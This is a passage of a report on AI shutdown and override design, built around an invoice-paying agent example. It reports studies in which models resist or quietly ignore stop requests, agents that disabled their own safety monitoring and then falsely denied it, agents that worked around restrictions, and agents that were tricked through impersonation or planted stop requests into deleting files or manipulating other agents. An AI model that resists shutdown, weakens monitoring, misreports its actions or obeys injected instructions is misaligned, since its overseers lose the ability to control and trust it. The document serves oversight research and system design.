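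Thornley's proposed solution drops completeness, the standard assumption that an agent comparing two outcomes either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. If an agent is indifferent between stopping at noon and running until five, the prospect of paying one more invoice by five will make it prefer to keep running. If it instead lacks any preference between the two, a small improvement to one of them doesn't create a preference. Thornley wants agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would choose the better of two ways to work until noon, but would give up nothing to run until five.

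*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Cullen and colleagues train agents towards this by lowering the reward when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. In a simplified version with two lengths, each run earns 1, multiplied by 0.9 for every earlier run of the same length. Over four runs, an agent that always chooses the long one earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44. An agent that can't remember its earlier runs and chooses at random earns about 3.71 on average, so training favours random choice.

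Cullen and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, where an agent could make the game last longer by moving onto a button. They scored agents on usefulness and on neutrality, which is highest when every game length is equally likely. The training produced high neutrality, and they consider it a promising way to remove resistance to shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* is more sceptical, partly because the usefulness score measures performance relative to the length of the run. An agent that pays invoices could therefore get full marks even if it stopped at noon on half its working days and paid far fewer invoices than it would have by working full days.

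The threat also rests on disputed assumptions. Turner and colleagues proved that, in certain environments, the best strategy tends to avoid shutdown for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that a result about most possible goals is weak evidence of how a particular agent will behave, because developers don't choose an agent's goals at random. The essay also argues that feasible technical fixes could remove the threat.

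Current language models often lack the stable preferences these theorems assume, and the same model may accept a stop instruction in one wording and ignore it in another. This inconsistency equally weakens any prediction that models will systematically protect themselves and any guarantee that they will obey. The theorems are most useful for showing designers which simple fixes will fail if agents come to pursue goals more consistently.

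### Why no fixed penalty is large enough

A deployer might hope to settle the matter with a penalty so large that disobeying a stop never pays. Benavoli and colleagues show when this works. Suppose an agent's total value is:

value = γ, if it follows the shutdown instruction + value of the tasks it completes

For a single task, the penalty γ only has to exceed the largest possible difference in task value. But the values of tasks add up if the agent keeps running. Suppose each payment is worth 1 to the agent and γ is 100,000. At 24 payments a minute, the payments system makes 34,560 a day, so the penalty outweighs one more day of work but not three, which are worth 103,680. No finite penalty works for every possible job, though one can work for a job whose total value has a firm upper limit.

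If γ is infinite, the agent can no longer tell good work from bad, because infinity plus 5 is no larger than infinity plus 3. Benavoli and colleagues instead have the agent compare options first by whether they follow the shutdown instruction, and by task value only when they tie. No number of completed payments can then outweigh a shutdown instruction, but the agent can still choose between two ways of paying an invoice. Preferences like these, where no amount of the lesser good adds up to the greater, are called non-Archimedean.

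If obeying a stop takes strict priority, a literal-minded agent could spend all its time making sure it can obey future stops, because almost any action slightly affects the chance that it will. Soares and colleagues made this point about "at all costs" rules, under which an agent might do nothing but check that it could still shut down. Benavoli and colleagues reply that a shutdown instruction is much clearer than a rule such as "do not kill", provided that the surrounding infrastructure can bring the system to a safe state.

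Developers would also have to get this ranking into a language model, which they train partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. Benavoli and colleagues show that if those choices don't record whether anyone had ordered a stop, the model learns whichever option was more common and favours running, or stopping, in every situation. They suggest building the ranking in and having the model learn only the value of tasks from data, but leave the implementation to future work.

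### How current models respond to a request to stop

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found that some models interfered with a shutdown in up to 97% of trials, despite an explicit instruction to allow it. Others rarely or never did. According to Benavoli and colleagues, most models resisted more often when the instruction was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message. Models are supposed to give the system prompt more weight, but a deployer can't assume that a stop rule works best there.

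The risk in ordinary work is hard to estimate from that result, because the researchers staged the conflict between an unfinished task and an announced shutdown. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, used more ordinary situations. They took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off partway, inserted a request to stop and noted what a model did next. The recordings covered 50 software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 and 50 sessions with real developers from the SWE-chat collection. They tested seven models with six wordings of the request at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

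Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that a stop request came from its trusted operator. Biyani and colleagues counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed the stop, refused it or kept working. The overall non-compliance rates were 0.8% for the software repairs, 3.6% for the command-line tasks and 1.4% for the developers' sessions.

In the developers' sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed from the signature that the request was genuine. On the other two sets, most non-compliant models issued another command for the task instead of openly refusing. A monitor that counted only refusals would have missed most of these cases.

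On the command-line tasks, models called the request suspicious in 39% of non-compliant responses, although few of those models used the signature check. Others said the task came first or was nearly finished. Some treated a computing-budget warning that told them to stop immediately as a reason to hurry. On the software repairs, about half gave no reason. A stated reason may not be the real cause, but "nearly finished" is a useful warning for the payments system, where invoices keep arriving and an agent could always give that reason.

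Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check. In another set of tests, they hid a false stop request in a file or query result that the model read during its task, so stopping was the wrong response. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks.

| Model | Ignored a request, with signature check | Ignored a request, without check | Obeyed a hidden false request, without check |
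|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When models had no way to check who sent a stop request, those that obeyed most readily were often the easiest to fool. Anyone who can send the company an invoice could try to halt Gemini's payments by writing a stop request into it. Fable 5 almost never fell for a false request, but it ignored 23% of real ones without the check and none with it. Much apparent resistance may therefore be doubt about who is asking, which a deployer can reduce by signing stop requests and giving the agents a way to verify them. DeepSeek was the exception, doing slightly worse on these tasks with the check, but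 the difference could be due to chance.

The timing of a request also matters, but its effect differs between models. DeepSeek's non-compliance on the software repairs rose from 1.6% near the start of a recording to 6.1% near the end. Qwen's non-compliance on the command-line tasks fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mainly because it questioned fewer requests. An assessor who sends only one request, at the start of a job, could misjudge either model.

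These are better estimates for ordinary work than the 97%, but they could still be too low. Models may behave better when they recognise a test. An agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a stop would get a perfect score. The agents were also working on tasks from users, and an agent with harmful goals of its own might resist more. All three sets involve software work, so the rate of resistance among agents that pay invoices is unknown.

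### Disclosed incidents and developers' rules

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but had no explanation that satisfied it.

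Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, from the same month, describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. There are too few cases to estimate a rate, but they are a reason to test more than whether an agent stops when told to. If an agent weakens monitoring, people take longer to notice that they need to stop it, and detection already takes up most of the stop time in the payments example.

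Some developers now put in writing how their models should respond to being stopped. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, an article in THE Journal, reports that the draft places human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. That resembles the strict ranking Benavoli and colleagues recommend, written in ordinary language. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it is evidence only of what the company intends. To find out how a model behaves, an assessor should ask for test results on the version the deployer will run.

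### How much the payments system may depend on cooperation

Small refusal rates add up across a group. If each of the five payment agents independently ignored 3.6% of stop requests, the chance that at least one would continue is 1 − 0.964⁵, or about 17%. At 0.3% per agent, the chance is still about 1.5%. But the agents may not be independent, because they run in similar harnesses and share a record, so a circumstance that leads one to continue could affect all of them.

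Even a perfect score is limited evidence that a model will comply. In the developers' sessions, four of the seven models complied in all 3,000 tests each was given. But each model's tests came from only 50 sessions, and responses within a session may resemble one another. Fifty sessions without a refusal show only, with 95% confidence, that a model refuses in fewer than about 6% of such sessions. If the 3,000 tests were independent, they would support a refusal rate below 0.1% at the same confidence level.

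The assessor should therefore not rely on the agents' cooperation when checking the 60-second and 12-payment limits. The gateway and the bank have to meet those limits even if every agent keeps running after being told to stop. This also covers an agent that an attacker has taken over, since its good record in tests no longer shows how it will behave.

An agent's cooperation can still help make a stop orderly. A category 1 stop allows a few seconds, and at the start of them the harness should send each agent a signed request to complete its records. The harness should also log every tool call an agent attempts after the request, because an agent that silently keeps working is easy to miss.

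Test results also help the deployer choose between models. If two models pay invoices equally well but one ignores verified stop requests 10 times as often, the deployer should use the other. Outside controls can have gaps, and the deployer would have to rely on them more often with the model that ignores more requests. The comparison holds only for the model versions, system prompt and method of delivering the stop request that the assessor tested.

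## Writing the override rules: who may stop, who may restart, whose command wins

The gateway and the bank can halt payments whatever the agents do, but they can't judge whether an order makes sense. Someone must decide beforehand whose order counts if a clerk orders a stop and a manager orders the work to continue. The override rules record that decision, the grounds for a stop, and the conditions for restarting.

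Perez divides the problem into four questions, which escalators, refineries and railways answer differently. The last column gives answers for the payments system.

| Question | Escalator | Refinery | Railway | Payments system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can people stop? | The steps, at once | The process, in a fixed order | One train, which affects those behind it | Payments, at the gateway and the bank |
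| Who may stop it? | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators, courts | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers act | Operators; accounts staff may pause it |
| What evidence is enough? | A visible hazard | A reading past a set limit | Signals listed in the rule book | A tripped cap, or a 5% chance of harm |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Anyone's | Certified experts and officials | Passengers and staff | Staff, suppliers and the bank |

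The person who sees a hazard often lacks the authority to act on it. US federal law assigns emergency shutdowns of process plants to qualified operators, while other employees may only refuse work they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge order one.

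A supplier may be the first to notice that someone is forging its invoices. The supplier shouldn't be able to close the gateway, but it needs a phone number to call, and the operator should be required to assess every report.

Unclear authority seems to be a common reason nobody stops a harmful AI system. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 recorded incidents and found no stop in about 80% of them. In cases such as fraud and biased risk scoring, where a stop was possible but absent, usually nobody had clear authority to order one. With agents and robots, the technical means to stop them were more often missing. The classification relied largely on published reports, so the figures are rough.

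### An order of precedence

The payments system can receive commands from five sources. From highest to lowest rank, they are:

1. a stop ordered by an authorised person
2. a stop or hold triggered by an automatic monitor
3. the deployer's policy, such as permission rules and spending caps
4. an instruction from a user, such as the employee who submitted the invoices
5. the agent's own plan

Only an order to stop has top priority. An operator's order to carry on doesn't cancel a monitor's hold, because the operator may be mistaken or an attacker may be using the operator's account. Ending the hold counts as a restart and must follow the restart rules.

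A monitor must also be able to override earlier approvals. IMDA says Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, lets a developer permanently approve a type of command. If a later command fits the approved pattern but also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can require a new approval. Users cannot override the deployer's policy, but they can make it stricter for themselves, for example by setting a lower spending limit than the company's for purchases made without approval.

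*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents with email, chat and file access, includes a case in which nothing enforced such a ranking. An agent called Ash had published researchers' names without their consent. One of them complained and rejected each remedy as inadequate, until Ash agreed to leave the chat server and refused to answer other users. After more than an hour, the agent's owner told Ash that the server belonged to Ash, and the agent immediately agreed to stay.

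Ash followed its owner's command in the end, but until then a person with no authority over it had been directing it. Ash also announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, then replied to the next person who wrote. The gateway should therefore apply the ranking to payments, because the agents might not.

The next table applies the ranking to conflicting commands and adds rules for when no command arrives.

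| Situation | What happens | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| An operator orders a stop, but a user wants the batch finished | Payments stop | People authorised to restart |
| Two operators disagree about whether to stop | Payments stop | People authorised to restart |
| A monitor stops payments, but the operator wants to continue | Payments stay stopped | People authorised to restart |
| A stop arrives after someone approves a payment but before it leaves | The gateway holds the payment and the approval lapses | An approver, after the restart |
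| A user requests a payment that policy forbids | The gateway refuses it | The owner of the policy |
| The agent's plan departs from the user's instruction | The instruction applies, within policy | The user |
| Nobody answers a request for approval within 30 minutes | The request goes to a deputy, then lapses after another 30 minutes; other payments continue | An approver, on a new request |
| The gateway loses contact with the stop service | Payments end when the gateway's 20-second permission expires | Nobody, until contact returns |
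| An agent drops out of contact | The gateway refuses its requests, and staff assume it is still running | The operator, after checking it |

IMDA recommends refusing an action by default if the human supervisors are unreachable or no approval policy covers it. Nineteenth-century railways had a similar rule. Staff clipped small explosive charges to the rail to warn approaching trains, and a driver who set one off had to stop. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, the driver then had to treat the lack of a further signal as a danger signal.

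As when the stop service fails, an agent that supports medical treatment needs to use a fallback that clinicians have chosen in advance instead of refusing.

### How likely must harm be to justify a stop?

An operator rarely knows for certain that something is wrong. Let p be the probability that harm is under way, C the cost of a needless stop, and H the harm that a justified stop would prevent, minus the cost of stopping. Stopping has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C, because the stop is needless if nothing is wrong. Continuing has an expected loss of p × H. Stopping is therefore better when:

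p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H)

In the payments example, suppose a needless stop costs 5,000 euros in staff time and late fees, and a justified one saves 95,000 euros, the value of about two minutes of payments. The threshold for stopping is then a 5,000 / (5,000 + 95,000), or 5%, chance that the stop is justified. Just above that threshold, about 19 in 20 stops will be needless, but stopping still costs less on average than carrying on. If every past stop turned out to be justified, the operators may be waiting too long.

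The threshold depends on what the stop costs and how much harm it can still prevent:

| Decision | C (euros) | H (euros) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | 5,000 | 95,000 | 5% |
| Pause it briefly | 500 | 95,000 | 0.5% |
| Stop it when the harm would otherwise last ten minutes | 5,000 | 480,000 | 1% |
| Stop an agent whose work is urgent | 95,000 | 5,000 | 95% |

A cheap pause is worth ordering on much weaker evidence than a full stop. Money that forgers have already received doesn't count towards H, because stopping won't recover it.

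One alarm may not justify a full stop. Suppose forgers attack in one hour out of 1,000, and an alarm sounds in 90% of those hours and 2% of normal ones. When it sounds, the probability of an attack is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.01998), or about 4%, which justifies a pause but not a full stop. If a second, independent alarm with the same accuracy also sounds, the probability rises to about 67%.

The harm from a needless stop is easy to underestimate. Perez describes the six-month ban on deepwater drilling that the US government imposed after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. *Agents of Chaos* describes a much smaller case, in which a user kept two agents talking by prompting them every few messages. To the owner of one agent, the exchange seemed endless, and the owner panicked and took that agent down. A pause would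 have given the owner time to discover the user's prompts.

### Who bears the cost of a needless stop

The formula gives the right threshold only if the person deciding counts all the costs. An operator who stops the payments needlessly will hear about every late invoice. But if a stop prevents a fraud, nobody sees the loss that would have occurred. Suppose the operator counts the full 5,000 euros of C but only a tenth of H. The operator's threshold is then 5,000 / (5,000 + 9,500), or about 34%, almost seven times the right one.

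Companies can have the same bias. As Perez notes, the party that profits from a system may have no incentive to interrupt it. In July 2026, halting the security tests would have delayed OpenAI, while Hugging Face suffered the intrusion. A fraud team that answers for forged payments but not for late ones may have the opposite bias and stop the system too readily, so that suppliers are paid late.

A deployer can reduce the first bias by charging the cost of needless stops to a central budget and promising not to punish anyone who orders one in good faith. The promise can exclude pranksters. London's railway byelaws, for example, penalise only people who activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause".

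### Many may stop, few may restart

Safety rules often let many people stop a system but only a few restart it, because a premature restart can cost more than a needless stop. In the payments example, a needless stop costs 5,000 euros, while a premature restart could lose 48,000 euros a minute.

Giving many people the right to stop the system still costs money. If 20 people each order one needless stop a year, those stops cost 100,000 euros, so sharing the right this widely has to prevent slightly more than one 95,000-euro loss a year to pay for itself. Some people will also misuse the right. A British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

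For the payments system, a better compromise than hiding the button is to let everyone in accounts order a pause but only the operators on duty order a full stop. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider.

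If only the finance manager may restart the system, a stop at 23:00 may last until 07:00, delaying 11,520 payments worth about 23 million euros. Operators who expect such delays will hesitate to stop the system. If a slow restart raises the cost of a needless stop to 20,000 euros, the threshold for stopping rises from 5% to about 17%. The deployer therefore needs deputies who can authorise a restart at any hour.

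### Checking that an order is genuine

The more people who can give orders, the easier it is for an outsider to pose as one of them. In another of the *Agents of Chaos* tests, a researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash detected that the user ID hadn't changed and refused. The researcher then opened a private channel, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation. There, Ash accepted the name as proof of identity and began to prepare a shutdown.

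The impostor also got Ash to delete the files holding its memory, tool settings and conversation records, and to transfer administrative access. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, so a few failed attempts are weak evidence that an agent is safe from this attack.

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's standing instructions. This helps on Discord but not on services without a stable ID, and it still relies on the agent to make the check. Perez recommends keeping authentication, the check of authority and the means of stopping independent of the agent. In the payments system, that could work as follows:

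1. The operator's device creates an order that contains the action, the system, the time and a number that nobody has used before.
2. The device signs the order with a secret key assigned to that operator.
3. The stop service checks the signature, the time and the number. The number prevents an attacker from copying an old restart order and sending it again.
4. The service checks whether the operator's role permits this action on this system.
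5. If everything is in order, the service closes or opens the gateway and records who gave the order.

The fourth step is necessary because a genuine sender can still lack authority. In a separate test, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow a "constitution" stored in an online document that the researcher could edit. The researcher added a holiday called "Agents' Security Test Day", on which Ash was supposed to make other agents shut down. Ash then sent another agent a manipulative email to get it to shut down. Verifying the sender wouldn't have helped, because the email did come from Ash. An agent should be able to report a problem with another agent, but the report shouldn't count as an order.

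These checks mustn't slow down an emergency stop. If the operator first has to spend 30 seconds logging in, the agent sends another 12 payments. Operators should log in at the start of their shift. A physical stop button in a locked control room doesn't need a login, because the lock keeps outsiders away. A restart is less urgent, so it can require a second login and a second person.

### Approval before an action

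An approval checkpoint holds an action until a person decides whether it may go ahead. IMDA recommends considering one for four kinds of action:

- **High-stakes actions**, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical decision.
- **Irreversible actions**, such as permanently deleting data or making payments.
- **Unusual actions**, such as using a database outside the agent's task.
- **Actions chosen by the user**, such as purchases above the user's own limit.

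If the deployer treated every payment as irreversible, people would have to approve one every 2.5 seconds. The ten-minute hold lets the deployer require approval only for large payments and for the roughly 14 an hour that go to first-time accounts. Reviewers then have time to read each invoice and are less likely to start approving requests without looking.

The person at a checkpoint may be able to approve, edit or reject the action. Bengio and colleagues report that LangChain, a software toolkit for agents, treats these as separate decisions for each tool call. Amazon's Bedrock Agents distinguishes confirming an action from taking back control to change its details. OpenAI's Operator refuses some high-risk tasks even with a person's approval.

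The deployer should also assign these powers separately. Rejecting a payment carries little risk, so many people can have that power. The power to approve one should depend on the person's spending limit. Editing is the most dangerous power, because someone who can change the account number and then approve the payment can send the money anywhere. An edited payment should go through the permission rules again and then to a different approver. For high-risk actions, IMDA also suggests requiring a written justification for the decision.

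An approval should cover a specific action for a limited time. In CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. For payments, permanent approval of an account would amount to a new policy, so the policy's owner should decide.

### When a machine should overrule a person

On some airliners, flight-envelope protection overrides pilot commands that would take the aircraft outside safe limits of speed, bank or nose angle. If a pilot pulls the stick fully back to avoid a hillside, the computers keep the aircraft just short of a stall. The case for giving computers this authority is strong when the limit is well defined, the computers react faster than a person could, and their data are reliable.

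In 2008, those data were wrong on a Qantas Airbus A330. The flight computers pushed the nose down twice in response to a danger that didn't exist, and more than 100 people were injured. The crew had to work out what was happening amid a stream of fault messages.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The original version relied on a single sensor, and Boeing didn't describe MCAS in the pilots' manual. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading remained high, it activated again five seconds after they released the switches. Another pair of switches would have disabled it, but the pilots first had to recognise the problem.

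The crew of Lion Air Flight 610 countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed in October 2018. A second crash, of an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, brought the total death toll to 346.

The operator of an agent system could face both problems. A monitor that silently holds payments could leave the operator searching for a fault at the bank, so every automatic hold should appear on the operator's screen with its cause and a way to have it reviewed. The hosting software could re-engage a stopped orchestrator by restarting it, so a stop must also disable automatic restarts. If someone reviews and releases a held payment, the monitor shouldn't hold it again on the same evidence.

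Both aircraft systems moved the aircraft, whereas a payment monitor mostly blocks payments. Blocking one by mistake delays an invoice, so the deployer can give the monitor broad authority to hold payments. It can have very little authority to make or reverse them, because a mistake there, such as automatically recalling payments from honest suppliers, creates new harm. If an agent's work can't wait, its monitor should also have less authority to block actions.

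### Conditions for restarting

No AI law or standard that Perez examined specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. Aviation has a clearer model. The US regulator grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 and lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again. In 2013, it let the Boeing 787 fly again only after airlines had modified the battery system that caused two incidents. Both orders required proof that the risk had been removed, but neither set a return date or required the accident investigation to be complete.

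Anthropic's two withdrawn models returned in a similar way, although no law required this process. The company trained a classifier to block the method shown to bypass the safeguards, the government validated the fix, and access returned in stages up to 1 July 2026. But OpenAI restarted its security tests in July before its leaders understood the problem, and later had to stop them again.

Restarting at a low rate limits the cost of a mistake. If the payments system resumes with one sub-agent making 2 payments a minute, forged invoices could cost 34,000 euros in the 8.5 minutes it takes to stop the system, instead of 408,000 at the full rate.

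An operator may end a pause after recording why the suspicion was wrong. After a full stop, whether a person or a monitor triggered it, the system may restart only when:

1. Staff have found the cause, or have blocked every route by which it could do further harm.
2. Someone has repeated the triggering event in a test, and the corrected system has handled it safely.
3. Staff have checked the uncertain payments with the bank and cleared the old queue.
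4. The monitors, the gateway stop and the bank stop have each passed a test since the incident.
5. Two authorised people have signed the restart order, at least one of whom has no responsibility for payment targets.
6. The order sets a reduced rate, the checks required before each increase, and the events that will stop the system again.

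## Making sure that people use the stop in time

Override rules can give an operator the authority to stop the payments, but the operator still has to notice the problem and act. In the payments example, noticing and deciding take 8 of the 8.5 minutes of stop time. That estimate assumes that somebody acts, but people sometimes don't use a stop that works.

Early on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders walked past for more than 20 minutes. Two pulled at him briefly, but none pressed the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

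Those riders had no training, but professionals can also fail to use a stop. Airline rules require pilots to abandon a landing and go around if the approach is unstable, for instance because the aircraft is too fast. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation project that found that pilots go around in only about 3% of unstable approaches. One likely reason is that most of these landings end safely. Payment operators would also find that continuing is usually harmless, because about 19 in 20 stops are needless at the 5% threshold.

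### How often a stop goes unused

Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI. Perez set aside 80 of the 1,480 incidents to develop the categories, and the models classified the other 1,400 without access to each other's answers. They first judged whether AI was central to the harm, which left 1,213 incidents. They then recorded what had stopped the system and, if nothing had, whether a stop would have been possible. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete didn't count as a stop.

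No stop occurred in 972 incidents (80%). Of the 241 stops, 76 were private decisions (such as a company withdrawing its own product), 58 were orders from government agencies, 41 were court orders and 34 were cut-offs by platforms or cloud providers. Only 32 were technical cut-offs built into the system.

In 340 of the 972 incidents where the system was not stopped, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but either the legal authority to order it or the technology was missing. The table shows how much the share of cases shifts from missing authority to missing technology as systems become more autonomous. The "available but unused" column is the total minus Perez's other figures.

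| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Available but unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces output only | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a person's decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |
| All | 1,213 | 241 | 340 | 506 | 126 |

Unused stops matter as much for agents as the missing authority and technology that Perez emphasises. A stop was available in 47 of the 82 agentic incidents where nothing stopped the system, so building one would not have been enough in most of these cases.

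The categories are hard to apply, however. The two models agreed in 91% of cases on whether AI was central, in 80% on what had stopped the system, and in only 60% on whether a stop was possible. If a company could have switched off its own system but no law required it to, one coder might call that an unused stop and another might call it missing authority. The models disagreed in this way on 273 of the 972 incidents. When no other rule settled the matter, Perez counted the stop as unused, which may make the figure of 340 too high. Perez personally settled the disagreements about agentic systems, so the figure of 47 depends partly on one person's judgement. Perez also rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed 5 of them.

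The finding about missing authority also depends on a rule that treats deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal problem. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. The study counts self-driving cars and patrol robots as "agentic". Only 6 of the 30 cases in which the technology was missing involved software agents, so the study contains little evidence about systems that pay invoices.

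The database contains only reported incidents, and people are less likely to report a stop that prevented harm, so the 80% figure is not the failure rate of stops in general.

### Why people miss what they are supposed to catch

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. It can affect the first decision of the day. Loss of vigilance develops when someone watches a process that rarely needs attention. Approval fatigue develops when someone gets so many requests that they stop reading them.

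Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on approvals. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what.

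Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain that decline, but not why most testers approved the command even near the start.

An automated check by a second AI model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check did slightly worse on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with the check where the stakes are high.

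People who review AI agents' code for real projects also become more lenient over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of such code by 400 reviewers. They approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the same months, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient towards all code.

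Some of that leniency may have been justified, because the agents received updates during the study and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. But the drop in comments suggests that reviewers were also looking less closely. Workload may have contributed, since the typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which could mean reviewers had a growing backlog.

Even people who keep checking can check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw an agent whose work could contain hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed them. Their confidence was about the same on every task, though their success at finding defects varied substantially. A payment reviewer could make the same mistake by checking that a forged invoice adds up and matches a purchase order when only the bank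 account is false.

Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to be enough to make people check an agent's actions closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than the others. The survey can't show why, but this finding is a reason not to rely on a briefing about risks.

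An approval request can also leave out what the user needs to make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files, and weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

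### Approving less and interrupting more

People can supervise an agent without approving every action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise agents in ordinary use. It used records of Claude Code sessions and a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Privacy rules kept staff from reading the records, so Claude classified them.

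New users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. It therefore argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action. The rise in interruptions supports this account, but it is weak evidence that users would catch a harmful action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or correct the agent (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too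 much. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction.

The agent's own pauses were another form of oversight. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. But an agent can only ask when it recognises that it is uncertain, and it may ask at the wrong moments.

Anthropic's figures from August 2026 are less reassuring. Users approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. Yet users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. People may reject a plan because they want a different result, so the approval and rejection rates don't measure the same kind of caution. But they suggest that people engage more with one decision about a whole task than with dozens about its parts. Anthropic has since made the automated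 check the default for many users.

These figures come from one company and mostly concern software, which people can usually test before releasing it. A payment operator who waits to see the result may be too late to stop the money from leaving.

### Does requiring human oversight make things worse?

In a 2022 study, Ben Green examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms. Perez reports that Green concluded such policies make the use of algorithms look legitimate by promising a check that people cannot perform. A government might then adopt a flawed system that it would otherwise have rejected. Similarly, if an agent's deployer tells an assessor that a person approves every risky payment, the assessor may accept weaker permission rules, even though the person catches very little.

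The main reply is that people can oversee a system when their task is narrow and they have rehearsed it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies in which people and agents working together did better than agents alone. It adds that people must be able to find unwanted behaviour and respond to it effectively.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised an agent that used websites containing manipulative designs, such as those that steer people towards a choice they wouldn't otherwise make. Human supervision helped avoid more of these designs, but participants concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and became less aware of the manipulative designs around it. They mostly accepted what the agent did, but when it explicitly asked them to confirm something, such as an order, they almost always examined it first.

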